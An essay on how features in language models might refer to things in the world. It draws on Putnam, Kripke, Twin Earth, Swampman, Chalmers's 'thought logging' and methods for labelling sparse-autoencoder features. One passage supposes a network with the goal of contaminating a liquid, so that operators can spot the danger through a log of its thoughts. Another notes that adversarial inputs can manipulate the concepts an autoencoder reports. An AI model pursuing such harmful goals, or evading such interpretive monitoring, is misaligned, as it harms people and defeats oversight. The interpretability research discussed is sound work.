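Suppose part of a network takes two inputs, each in state A or B, and outputs A if both inputs are A and B otherwise. It computes "and" if A stands for true and B for false, but "or" if A stands for false and B for true. To choose between these interpretations, we need to know more, such as which state leads the network to assert something.

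### Resemblance between structures

A map resembles France because the distances between its dots are proportional to the distances between the towns, even though the dot for Paris looks no more like Paris than the dot for Lyon does. A set of features could resemble a domain in the same way.

Researchers have found such resemblances in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' vectors for colour words with a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements were similar, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world.

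A probe that predicts longitude as a weighted sum of activations can't show that a direction refers to east rather than west. If we reverse the sign of every weight, the new probe predicts the longitudes of a mirror-image world just as accurately. The researchers chose the correct version because they already had the coordinates.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, nevertheless argues that such resemblances give a model a form of reference. Søgaard distinguishes strong referential semantics, which connects a model to the world, from a weak kind, which connects it to another representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or measurements of brain activity. The evidence for the weak kind is that researchers can align a language model's vectors with these other representations. They have also produced bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vectors of two languages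 without any translations to start from. Søgaard thinks this would have been impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to each other. But people who speak different languages write about much the same things, so the relations between words might be similar enough to explain the dictionaries, and alignment between text and pictures would be better evidence.

### Do different networks arrive at one geometry?

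In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from text or pictures. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether directions from a text-only language model would work in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each word, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation that carried the language model's directions for 1,446 words onto Qwen3-VL's directions for the same words, and applied it to words left out of the fit. When they added the rotated difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions to one half of a picture showing two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant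 in that half. In tests like this, it named the new object 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without the change and never when the rotation came from wrongly paired words.

Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures and text together, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text, pairing each with 23 language models. The rotated direction raised the score of the intended class in all 437 combinations. The average increase was 3.1 nats, compared with 13.5 nats for the classifier's own direction, so the match was real but partial. About two-thirds of the effect also extended to closely related classes.

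In these experiments the researchers supplied the pairs of words that anchored one space to the other. Others have tried to match the spaces without any pairs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, averaged a vision model's vectors for each class of picture and a language model's vectors for each class name. They then searched for the pairing π of classes with names that minimises

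mismatch = Σ (*X*ᵢⱼ − *Y*π(i)π(j))²

where *X*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two classes in the vision model and *Y* gives the distances in the language model. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 pairings. With the best vision model, the search paired 80% of the classes correctly on one set of pictures and 100% on another. Accuracy fell on larger sets.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated between the vector spaces of different text models, again without paired examples. On texts like those used in training, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, accuracy was 100% for some pairs of models but only 1% for another. For vision and language, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that alignment without paired examples works "at least at a coarse level",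 and that adding a few improves it greatly.

The match between text and pictures may be only coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated a test by Huh and colleagues with a much larger collection of captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. The lists overlapped by 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 pairs, but by only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. Two language models, or two vision models, still agreed well in the larger collection. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the length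 of the lists to 1% of the collection, agreement remained stable as the collection grew.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, draw a different distinction. They find that vision and language models increasingly agree about *which* items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but agree much less about exact distances. Their measure gives each shared relation the weight

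e^(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂|/τ)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two models' distances, adjusted for scale. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but only about 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. As τ gets smaller, the improvement with more capable models gradually flattens out. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) is more favourable to convergence, reporting that the directions from one item to another are largely the same across 44 vision and language encoders.

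Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, and trained models scored 0.612. Murphy and Brostow used a corrected version of the measure and found the opposite. Their trained language models scored 0.78, and randomising the layers while keeping the trained output vectors reduced this to 0.57. Training therefore seems to contribute to the similarity, but a high score alone does not show that it did.

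These results suggest that structure can help to separate a feature for dogs from one for aeroplanes, but they give less reason to expect that it can separate features for two similar breeds of dog. Even if the structures of two networks matched perfectly, the match would only relate the networks to each other and would not establish what in the world their features refer to.

### Newman's objection

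In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if we say only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we say almost nothing except how many things there are.

To prove this, suppose that a network has features for Paris, Berlin and Rome, and that the distances between the features are proportional to those between the cities (880, 1,100 and 1,180 kilometres). We can match the features one-to-one with any three other things, say a teapot, Napoleon and the Moon, and define a relation that assigns to each pair of these things the distance between the corresponding features. Under this relation, the three things have exactly the same structure as the features. The same construction works for any number of features, provided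 there are at least as many things.

Søgaard responds that the network's measure of distance is fixed in advance, that its relations are interpretable and that the match with the world is only approximate. Fixing the distance measure fixes the relation between the features, but Newman's construction changes the relation between the things in the world. Calling the network's relations interpretable doesn't help either, if it means we can already tell that they stand for distance or time. Søgaard is right that the experiments are not trivial, since Abdou and colleagues compared the models with an independently measured colour space and could have found no match. But the researchers themselves chose colour as the domain for comparison.

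### A map and its mirror image

Suppose a network's distances stand for distances in a particular village. The network represents each of four places with two numbers. Feature L is active for places whose first number is negative, and feature R for places whose first number is positive.

| Place | Map | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Church | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bakery | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| School | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
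| Mill | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

On both maps, the bakery and the school are 6 apart, each is 5 from the mill and 3 from the church, and the mill is 4 from the church. Reflection changes the sign of every first number, but distances stay the same because they depend on the square of the difference between two places' first numbers. If the bakery is to the left of someone at the church facing the mill, L means "left" on the first map and "right" on the second, and the distances fit both meanings equally well.

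If we move the school to (2, 0), it is 2 from the church, 5 from the bakery and about 4.5 from the mill. Every place now has a different set of distances to the others, so only one pairing of the network's places with those in the village preserves all the distances. We can identify the bakery, so we can tell that L is active for places on the left.

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, the correct alignment of two models is the only possible one if and only if the data distribution breaks every symmetry, which they show it normally does. Practical methods also rely on this asymmetry. To align images with written reports, the procedure in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) tries all 1,024 ways of flipping the ten leading directions and keeps the one that makes the distances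 agree best.

Lopsided data therefore removes many mirror images, but the theorem assumes that both models represent data from the same source. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make a similar assumption in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, where they prove that models trained in a certain way on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data come from one world. In the example, we assumed that the network represents this particular village. If another village were its exact mirror image, with the bakery on the right, the network's distances would fit that village too, with L meaning "right". Only something outside the structure, such as which village the training data came from, could determine which one the network represents. Water and Putnam's XYZ pose the same problem because they play the same role in people's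 lives.

### Can more theory help?

Putnam's model-theoretic argument, from around 1980, was meant to show that adding more structure, though a natural response, cannot fix reference. The argument is meant to hold even if the network has features for "left-hand side", "cause" and "refers to".

The argument concerned theories, which consist of sentences. We can reinterpret the sentence "Paris is north of Rome" so that "Paris" refers to Rome and "Rome" refers to Paris. The sentence is still true if "is north of" now means "would be north of if Paris and Rome traded places". If we adjust all the other words to match, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. So no set of sentences, however large, can rule out the new interpretation just by being true.

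We might add a further theory to specify which interpretation we intended. Müller (1993) explains why Putnam thought this would fail in *Einleitung*, the introduction to a German collection of Putnam's essays. The further theory also has several interpretations, and so does any theory we add to interpret it. Likewise, a new feature for "cause" could help determine what other features refer to only if something had already determined that it stands for causation.

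Putnam turned this argument against causal theories as well, since the words "cause" and "refer" can also be reinterpreted. Devitt and Lewis replied that he had misunderstood what a causal theory claims. On such a theory, causation itself connects "gold" to gold, not anyone's acceptance of a theory that contains the word "causation". The reply seems correct, though it leaves the qua problem unsolved. It applies even more clearly to a feature, which could have a causal history even if the network represented no facts about causes.

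### Natural properties

Lewis's own answer to Putnam was that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. Being made of gold is a natural property, in that gold things are genuinely alike, while being either gold or a teapot is not. On this view, the correct interpretation has to fit what speakers say and give their words reasonably natural referents. If Putnam objects that this is just more theory, Lewis can reply as before that the referents have to *be* natural, whatever the word "natural" refers to.

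This deals well with the teapot, Napoleon and the Moon, because the relation we invented for them is extremely unnatural and distance is not. It would also favour "water" over "water or one of these thirty mislabelled glasses" as a feature's referent. But naturalness can't decide between left and right, or between H2O and XYZ, because the options in each pair would be equally natural. It would also count against the correct interpretation of a feature that tracks a gerrymandered category, such as bus stops, lobbies and queues taken together.

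### Putting the history into the description

Causal descriptivism, which Frederick Kroon and Lewis defended, lets descriptivists accept Kripke's examples. It holds that speakers associate a name with a description of its causal history, such as "whatever lies at the origin of the chain through which I got this name". Someone who knows nothing about Feynman except his name could still pick him out with this description.

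The view explains how something in a speaker's mind could select the right causal chain. But history still determines whom the description fits, as it does with the description Nozick suggested. The view is also hard to extend to features. A chatbot can print "by 'water' I mean what people in my training texts called water", but that sentence is an output, not a feature. We have no reason to think that a feature active on passages about rain comes with a description of its own origin. Even if another feature supplied one, that feature would already have to represent causes and origins.

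### A few points of contact

Structure and causal contact may fix reference better together. In the symmetrical village, we can't tell from the distances which place is the bakery, but one causal link between the bakery and the network's representation of it would settle that. We could then identify the school from the distances, and L would mean "left". Similarly, Patel and Pavlick (2021) used a small grid made of text to show a language model what "left" means, then tested whether it could apply "right".

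This combination could explain how a feature refers to something that had little direct influence on it. Leverrier used Neptune's effect on the observed orbit of Uranus to work out where Neptune was before anyone had identified it through a telescope. If training has connected some of a network's features to things in the world, the relations between features could similarly help determine what the rest refer to.

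Structure can also distinguish networks trained on the same texts. Søgaard imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. A theory based only on the models' training texts would treat the two alike. A theory of selection could distinguish them, because training strengthened a different connection in each, but a researcher would have to look inside the networks to find out which connection.

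Søgaard, drawing on Shea's work, argues that a resemblance between structures matters for reference only if the network uses the relations between its features, and the match between those relations and relations in the world directly explains the network's success. This excludes the invented relation between the teapot, Napoleon and the Moon, which doesn't explain how well a network answers questions about cities. Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on what we find simple or useful. If the success being explained is what shaped the network in training, the account also includes history again.

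Søgaard ends with a mixed view, on which internal structure naturally fixes the reference of some concepts, such as colours, and chains of communication fix that of others, such as proper names. This is plausible for colours because their arrangement is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so swapping yellow and blue would change their relations to light and dark. The view is less clear when structure and history support different labels. Suppose most of the examples that shaped a feature showed alcohol, but its relations to the features for rain, rivers and ice are those we would expect of a water feature. A structural theory favours "water" and a historical one favours "alcohol", and saying that both factors matter does not settle which label is correct.

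## Would identical networks with different histories refer to different things?

We can find out what history adds to structure by comparing two networks that have the same structure but different histories. We can model such a pair on Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet that has XYZ where Earth has H2O.

### The same weights on two planets

1. Until 1750, people on the two planets write exactly the same texts, letter for letter. Those on Earth are writing about H2O and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. (Later texts would have to differ, because chemists would publish different formulas.)
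2. Centuries later, engineers on each planet train a language model on these old texts. They use the same code and the same random seed, so the models have the same starting weights and receive the texts in the same order.
3. Each training step follows the rule *w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*(*w*ₜ, *b*ₜ), where *w* stands for the weights, *b* for the batch of text, *g* for the slope of the error and η for a constant. The starting weights are the same and so is every batch, so the weights are the same after every step.
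4. Researchers on each planet train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, again with the same code and seed. Both groups find a feature that is active on passages about rain, rivers and wells, and both label it "water".

Step 3 takes some care on real computers because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of operations. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, but engineers can prevent this by fixing the order.

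If features inherit their referents from human words, the feature on Earth refers to H2O and its twin refers to XYZ. A theory of selection also implies this if training favoured each feature for carrying information about the local liquid. Even Ostertag, who criticises the appeal to history, accepts that history explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ. On a purely structural theory, the two features have the same content. The theories may still agree about features for plurals or the letters w-a-t-e-r, which are the same on both planets.

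If history fixes reference, examining a network's weights and activations cannot reveal whether a feature refers to H2O or XYZ. The weights and activations are the same on both planets, so any method that uses only them must give the same answer on both.

Both researchers' labels are correct. "Water" is a word for XYZ on Twin Earth, so a researcher there can name the right liquid without knowing any chemistry. The label is correct only because the researcher speaks the language of the training texts. If someone on Earth received the Twin Earth file without knowing its origin and labeled the feature "water", the label would be wrong, and no test of the network could reveal the mistake.

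### Does the difference explain anything?

Researchers usually attribute content to a feature to explain what the network does, but the two models print the same answer to every prompt. *Understanding AI* (2024) describes this tension in externalism, which seems to make content causally inert even though philosophers typically posit mental representations to explain behaviour. The argument is that a property of a feature helps explain behaviour only if changing that property can change behaviour. The two water features refer to different things, but the models behave identically, so whether a feature refers to H2O or XYZ explains nothing about what the model does.

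An externalist could deny that the models do the same thing, since one gives advice about H2O and the other about XYZ. Fodor objected to this kind of reply, arguing that we have to compare causes in the same setting. If someone swapped the two files overnight, users on both planets would get the same answers they would have got without the swap.

A better reply is that we also want to explain why a network succeeds or fails. Suppose XYZ, unlike H2O, explodes under a pressure that nobody had reached by 1750. When asked what to put in a modern boiler, both models recommend water. The boiler on Earth works and the one on Twin Earth blows up. The weights can't explain the difference because they are the same. *Wide* content, which depends on a system's surroundings, can help here because one model's advice is true of the local liquid and the other's is false.

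This is clearer evidence for the role of the environment than for the role of history. If we moved the model from Earth to Twin Earth, its advice would wreck boilers there too, even though its water feature had formed through texts about H2O. The explosion depends on the liquid now in the boiler. We would still need the historical referent to decide whether the advice was false or merely misunderstood, and its history helps explain why the model has the feature.

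*Narrow* content depends only on what is inside the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, philosophers disagree about whether it exists. On one proposal, it works as meaning does on Lewis's view. The water feature's narrow content would then be a rule that gives H2O as the referent on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Both models would have the same rule, which would explain why they behave the same way, but we would need to know a model's surroundings to work out what its feature refers to.

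### Egan's challenge

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, doubts that content of this kind belongs in the explanation at all. One of Egan's examples is Visua, an imaginary visual mechanism whose states correlate with edges in an animal's surroundings. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physically identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. A textbook could say that Visua represents edges and its twin represents shadows. It could also use a new word, "edgedow", for both. In Egan's story, the interplanetary edition sells badly because readers need appendices to connect edgedows with anything they wanted to understand. ("Edgedow" isn't narrow either, since a third planet could be different again.)

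Egan concludes that the choice of content depends on the audience. The theory proper describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it does so, and the facts about the environment that make this useful. The description of what the mechanism represents is a *gloss*, which informally connects the theory to readers' questions. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives the example of a state in a frog that correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A theorist may choose any of the three as the content, depending on whether the question is about ecology, survival or the mechanism. On this view, "water" is a more or less useful label for a feature, and there is no further fact about reference that could make the label wrong.

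Researchers can explain much about a network without mentioning anything outside it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, changing something inside the network and running it must give the same result, once translated into the algorithm's terms, as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. In one of their examples, a small network receives four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two results agree. This algorithm explains the network's output whether the inputs stand for coloured tiles or for votes. The twin language models would implement all the same algorithms. However, Geiger and colleagues don't draw Egan's conclusion, and they treat an internal state's causes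 and effects as a source of its content.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir identifies a danger for Egan's division between the theory proper and the gloss. If we need content to identify a computation, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. The mechanism that computes "and" or "or", depending on which of its states stands for true, is an example of how this could happen. Egan could describe it as a table of states A and B and leave truth out, but then the theory proper would no longer include the claim that the mechanism computes "and".

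Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standard for explanation and argues that content can meet it. The evidence is an experiment on monkeys in which Chang and Tsao (2017) described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each face cell's response was close to a weighted sum of these numbers. Shape had the most weight in some cells and appearance in others. Heemskerk argues that all these cells compute the same kind of function, so the theory has to distinguish them by what they represent. Egan could answer that sums with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk replies that the weights explain face recognition only if we know which aspect of a face each number measures.

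Artificial neurons also compute weighted sums, so this defence applies to them too, but it doesn't help the historical theorist with the twins. Heemskerk requires that a change in content change how well the system performs a task or how it performs it. The system's earlier stages must be able to detect the content and its later stages to use it. Replacing H2O with XYZ would meet neither requirement. Even "face" counts as a gloss for Heemskerk, because Chang and Tsao defined shape precisely but didn't define a face. "Water" would presumably be a gloss on most features for the same reason.

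The defence therefore supports labels that specify precisely what a network can distinguish. Like externalism, Egan's view does not support the idea that the weights are enough, because it also uses facts about the environment to explain success. Egan and the externalist disagree about whether those facts give the feature a referent.

### Weights without a history

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and assembles an exact duplicate of a person. A network's weights could in principle also arise by chance, though the probability that random bits would match a model with a billion 16-bit weights is about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. The random network would answer questions exactly as the trained one does, but on a historical theory its "water" feature would refer to nothing.

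Many philosophers find this kind of result incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the most important reason colleagues gave for not accepting theories that base content on a history of selection. It is hard to believe that Swampman, who talks and may have experiences, is thinking about nothing. The intuition seems weaker for features, since few people have an equally firm opinion about whether a direction in activation space refers to anything.

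In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Shea's response to argue that a language model doesn't need an evolutionary past to represent things. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman deals with his surroundings and learns from the results. Shea's account fits ordinary training well, since a network starts with random weights and feedback then shapes them. It applies less well to a network that arises by chance and never learns afterwards. Such a network could give correct answers for years without acquiring any content, unless its owners' decision to keep it because it works counts as selection.

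Hand-written weights do have a history, because somebody chose them. An engineer might set the weights of a small image detector so that it responds to blue, rippled areas, intending it to detect water. Landau and Keren count design as a possible source of function, so the engineer's intention could be a reason to take water, rather than blue ripples, as the referent. But an engineer who typed in a trained model's weights from a printout would only be copying that model.

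### Copied, edited, merged and distilled networks

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo whose outputs are about ducks, and an identical copy on a computer in Austin. Kripke's chain needs speakers who intend to keep a name's reference, and a file transfer involves no such speakers. The copy is still quite unlike Swampman, because its weights result from the training in Oslo, and different training there would have produced a different copy. Selection theorists can add that copies inherit functions, as a child's heart inherits the function of pumping blood. Companies run many copies of the same model, so if copying destroyed reference, almost none of the features in use would refer to anything.

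In their next case, engineers have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one that recognises eiders. They give a description of an eider's typical colouring to a program that adjusts the weights to match, without using any photographs of eiders. If the training photographs fix the referent, the output is still about black ducks and the network is wrong whenever it responds to an eider, but if the engineers' intention fixes it, the output is now about eiders. The second result is more plausible, and resembles Leverrier's use of a description to name Neptune. Cappelen and Dever say that the answer depends on whether such a complicated causal route preserves reference. The answer could also differ between hidden features in the same network. A feature for bill shape might keep its referent after the adjustment, while a feature for plumage might not.

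In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) changed a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Chalmers calls this, in effect, editing a belief. That description makes sense only if the model's states still refer to the tower in Paris, so that the model is now wrong about it. Causal theories support this assumption because the edit doesn't remove the history that connects the model to the tower. On a descriptivist theory, enough such edits might stop the model from referring to the tower, and it would then have no false beliefs about it.

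Engineers can merge two differently fine-tuned copies of a model by averaging their weights, which gives the merged model two histories. Suppose that a unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. In one copy, the sum is 4 for a picture of water and −2 for a picture of alcohol. In the other, it is −2 for water and 4 for alcohol. If the inputs to the unit are the same in both copies, averaging the weights gives a sum of 1 for each picture, so the merged unit responds to both liquids, which neither original did. A causal theorist could say that it refers partially to each. On a theory of selection, the merged unit has not yet been selected for this response, though engineers may select it if they test several merged models and keep the best.

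In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Training with log loss pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities, just as it pushed SmartCredit towards the true proportions. If the teacher gives a wrong word a probability of 0.3, the student has the lowest loss when it also gives that word 0.3.

For Koch, the student's words could still refer, since the chain from the original writers would have one more link. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that such a chain exists, so on its view the reference of the student's words would have to come from the intentions of the student's designers. Hidden features are a harder case, because the student has to form its own features instead of copying the teacher's.

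Selection is also less direct for a student model. Cojocariu objects that even an ordinary language model has only a second-hand connection to the world, through human raters, and calls this "inherited ancestry". Theories of selection gained their credibility from animals, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing, while training selects language models for producing suitable language. The objection is stronger for a student, which learns the teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. But where the teacher's probabilities depend on facts about water, a feature that carries information about water can help the student match them, so training may still select the feature for carrying that information.

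| Network | Causal chain | Selection history | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in Austin | Reference preserved if copying can replace intention | Preserved, because copies inherit functions | Preserved |
| Duck recogniser adjusted for eiders | Black ducks, unless the description creates a new link to eiders | Black ducks, until success with eiders helps to shape or keep the network | Changes with the weights |
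| Merged model | Partial reference to what each original referred to | Unsettled until engineers select it for something | Depends on the new relations |
| Student model | Preserved if the teacher's words refer | Preserved where matching the teacher depends on the facts | Preserved if the student develops similar relations |
| Chance duplicate | No reference | No reference unless selection begins | The same as in the trained model |

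### What could a thought log record?

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret networks in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. Identifying active concepts isn't enough, because if the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the network might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would list a network's important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that a certain queen move will win, with a probability of 0.8, and then the goal of making that move.

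Comparing the twin language models shows which parts of such a log researchers could read from inside. Whether a state works as a goal or a judgment depends on how the network uses it, which is the same in both models. The strength of a judgment and the way its parts fit together are also the same. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who used probes to find which name a model had combined with which country, and so recovered statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." Contents about arithmetic or the rules of chess should be the same on both planets, but judgments about water would differ if externalism is right. Researchers also can't tell from inside whether a judgment about the world is true, so they can't read off what a network *knows*, as opposed to what it takes to be true.

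Chalmers recognises the problem and lets an interpreter use the network's history and relevant facts about its environment as well as its weights. The computer's own records wouldn't be enough, however, because the twin models have the same code, data and training logs. The history would have to include the people who wrote the texts and the liquid they drank.

Chalmers suggests three ways to accommodate externalism. Interpreters could include facts about the environment, although it isn't obvious in advance which facts to specify, and some may be unknown. They could restrict the log to narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many purposes. Or they could use environmental facts when they have them and fall back on relatively narrow descriptions when they don't, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Chalmers expects this to lose little explanatory power.

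That seems right for predicting what a network will do next. If a network has the goal of contaminating the clear liquid around here, its operators don't need to know any chemistry to see the danger. The loss is greater for names. If all a model has learned about Feynman is that he was a physicist, a reader of the log couldn't tell from any description whom the model's judgments are about, unless the description mentioned the history of the training texts.

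We also need to settle which place "here" refers to. Cappelen and Dever similarly ask what counts as the context of utterance for a system called Lockdown, whose outputs might mean that something is safe in that context. For a chatbot, "here" could be where its training texts came from, where the computer is or where the user is. If the file in the boiler case has been moved from Earth to Twin Earth, these readings can make the difference between safe and disastrous advice. Using the clear liquid around here is safe if "here" means where the training texts came from, but disastrous if it means where the user is.

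## What do the methods that label features measure?

Chalmers's thought log is a long-term aim, but researchers already need something like it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One way to find out is to read the labels of the features that were active. An autoencoder can have a million features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The methods for writing and checking labels differ in whether they test a claim about correlation, information, use or reference.

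### Describing what activates a feature

Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure for neurons in 2023. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe it as standard for the features of sparse autoencoders too. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers run the network on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. They take the passages on which it is most active, sometimes with a few weaker examples.
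3. A language model describes what these passages have in common. Its description becomes the label.
4. A second language model, the judge, receives the label and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
5. The label's score depends on how often the judge is right.

Two common measures of such predictions are precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of the passages the judge chose that activate the feature. Recall is the proportion of the activating passages that the judge chose.

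Suppose a test set contains 100 passages, of which 40 are about water and 60 are about law, football and music. The water feature is active on 36 of the water passages and 4 of the others. A judge who correctly applies the label "water" chooses the 40 water passages, so precision and recall are both 36/40, or 0.90. A judge who correctly applies the label "clear liquid" chooses the same 40 passages, because no other clear liquid is mentioned in the test set, so both labels get the same score.

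To separate them, researchers could add 20 passages about vodka, acetone and white spirit:

| Test set | "Water": precision | "Water": recall | "Clear liquid": precision | "Clear liquid": recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 passages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 more, with the feature active on 18 of them | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 20 more, with the feature active on none of them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

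A high score on the original set supports only the correlation claim. High scores on test sets with near misses support the information claim, but someone must first think of the near misses to include.

Even the best test set would not test whether features refer by causal history. If the feature is active on 18 of the 20 new passages, the label "water" gets the same score whether the feature is wrong about those 18 passages or the label is wrong.

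### Descriptivism about features

Labelling a feature by its inputs resembles descriptivism. In the version Kripke describes, a name refers to whatever fits most of the beliefs a speaker associates with it. Similarly, the usual procedure gives a feature the label that fits most of the inputs associated with it, and gives more weight to the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Both allow some exceptions. Once a researcher chooses the label "water", the 4 passages about law, football and music can count as mistakes. But under either, a feature could never be mistaken about most of the inputs that activate it, because a different label would then fit more of them. A historical theory allows for widespread error, as Kripke did in the Gödel case. If training selected a feature for tracking water, the feature could still refer to water in a setting where most of its activations are errors.

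The vote also depends on which texts researchers use. If they took all their passages from reviews of cocktail bars, the label might be "spirits", even though the network and its history would be the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, a result cited in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). By contrast, the person "Gödel" refers to doesn't depend on which users of the name we question.

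The comparison with descriptivism isn't exact. A speaker's beliefs are already about something, whereas the inputs cause the feature's activity, so the procedure also has something in common with the simplest causal theory. Kripke's arguments are compatible with using the procedure to collect evidence. Most of what people believe about someone is usually true, so their beliefs are a good guide to whom they mean. The arguments count only against the further claim that a feature refers to water *because* "water" is the description that best fits its inputs.

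### Passages that a feature misses

Researchers who start from passages that activate a feature can easily overlook similar passages that don't. For example, a feature labeled "harmful requests" might be active on only some kinds of harmful request. Tian and colleagues looked for such gaps without using labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short extracts that activated the feature and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's *sensitivity* as the proportion of these new texts that activated it.

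Tian and colleagues tested an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in the usual procedure, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The true proportions may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude about four-fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled, and the remaining ones were probably simpler than average. The excluded features were too rare or were no longer active once the text around them had been shortened. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders.

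The language model might have written bad imitations. To check this, people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with extracts that did activate it, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the extracts, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Tian and colleagues also gave the writing model the feature's automatic label, which made its texts less likely to activate the feature. They thought some labels were too general.

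Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, one known cause of low sensitivity. Because training favours using few features at a time, an autoencoder that has a feature for algebra may leave its feature for mathematics inactive on passages about algebra. A water feature could likewise be inactive on passages about swimming pools. If the feature refers to water, it has missed some, but the network may still contain all the relevant information. The gap would then come from how the autoencoder divides up the network's activity. Sensitivity tests the information claim, but a low result doesn't show whether the network or the autoencoder is responsible.

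Deliberate changes to the input are a harsher test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that tiny adversarial changes can manipulate the concepts an autoencoder shows. When this happens, it is unclear whether the feature or its label is wrong, as with the altered photograph of a stop sign.

### Labelling a feature by its effects

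A description of what activates a feature can leave out what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John. The neuron seems to be connected to the name itself rather than to the program or the person.

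Other methods take account of such effects. An "output-centric" method from 2025 supplements the usual procedure with information about the words a feature promotes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and start from the weights alone, with no test passages and no language model to write descriptions.

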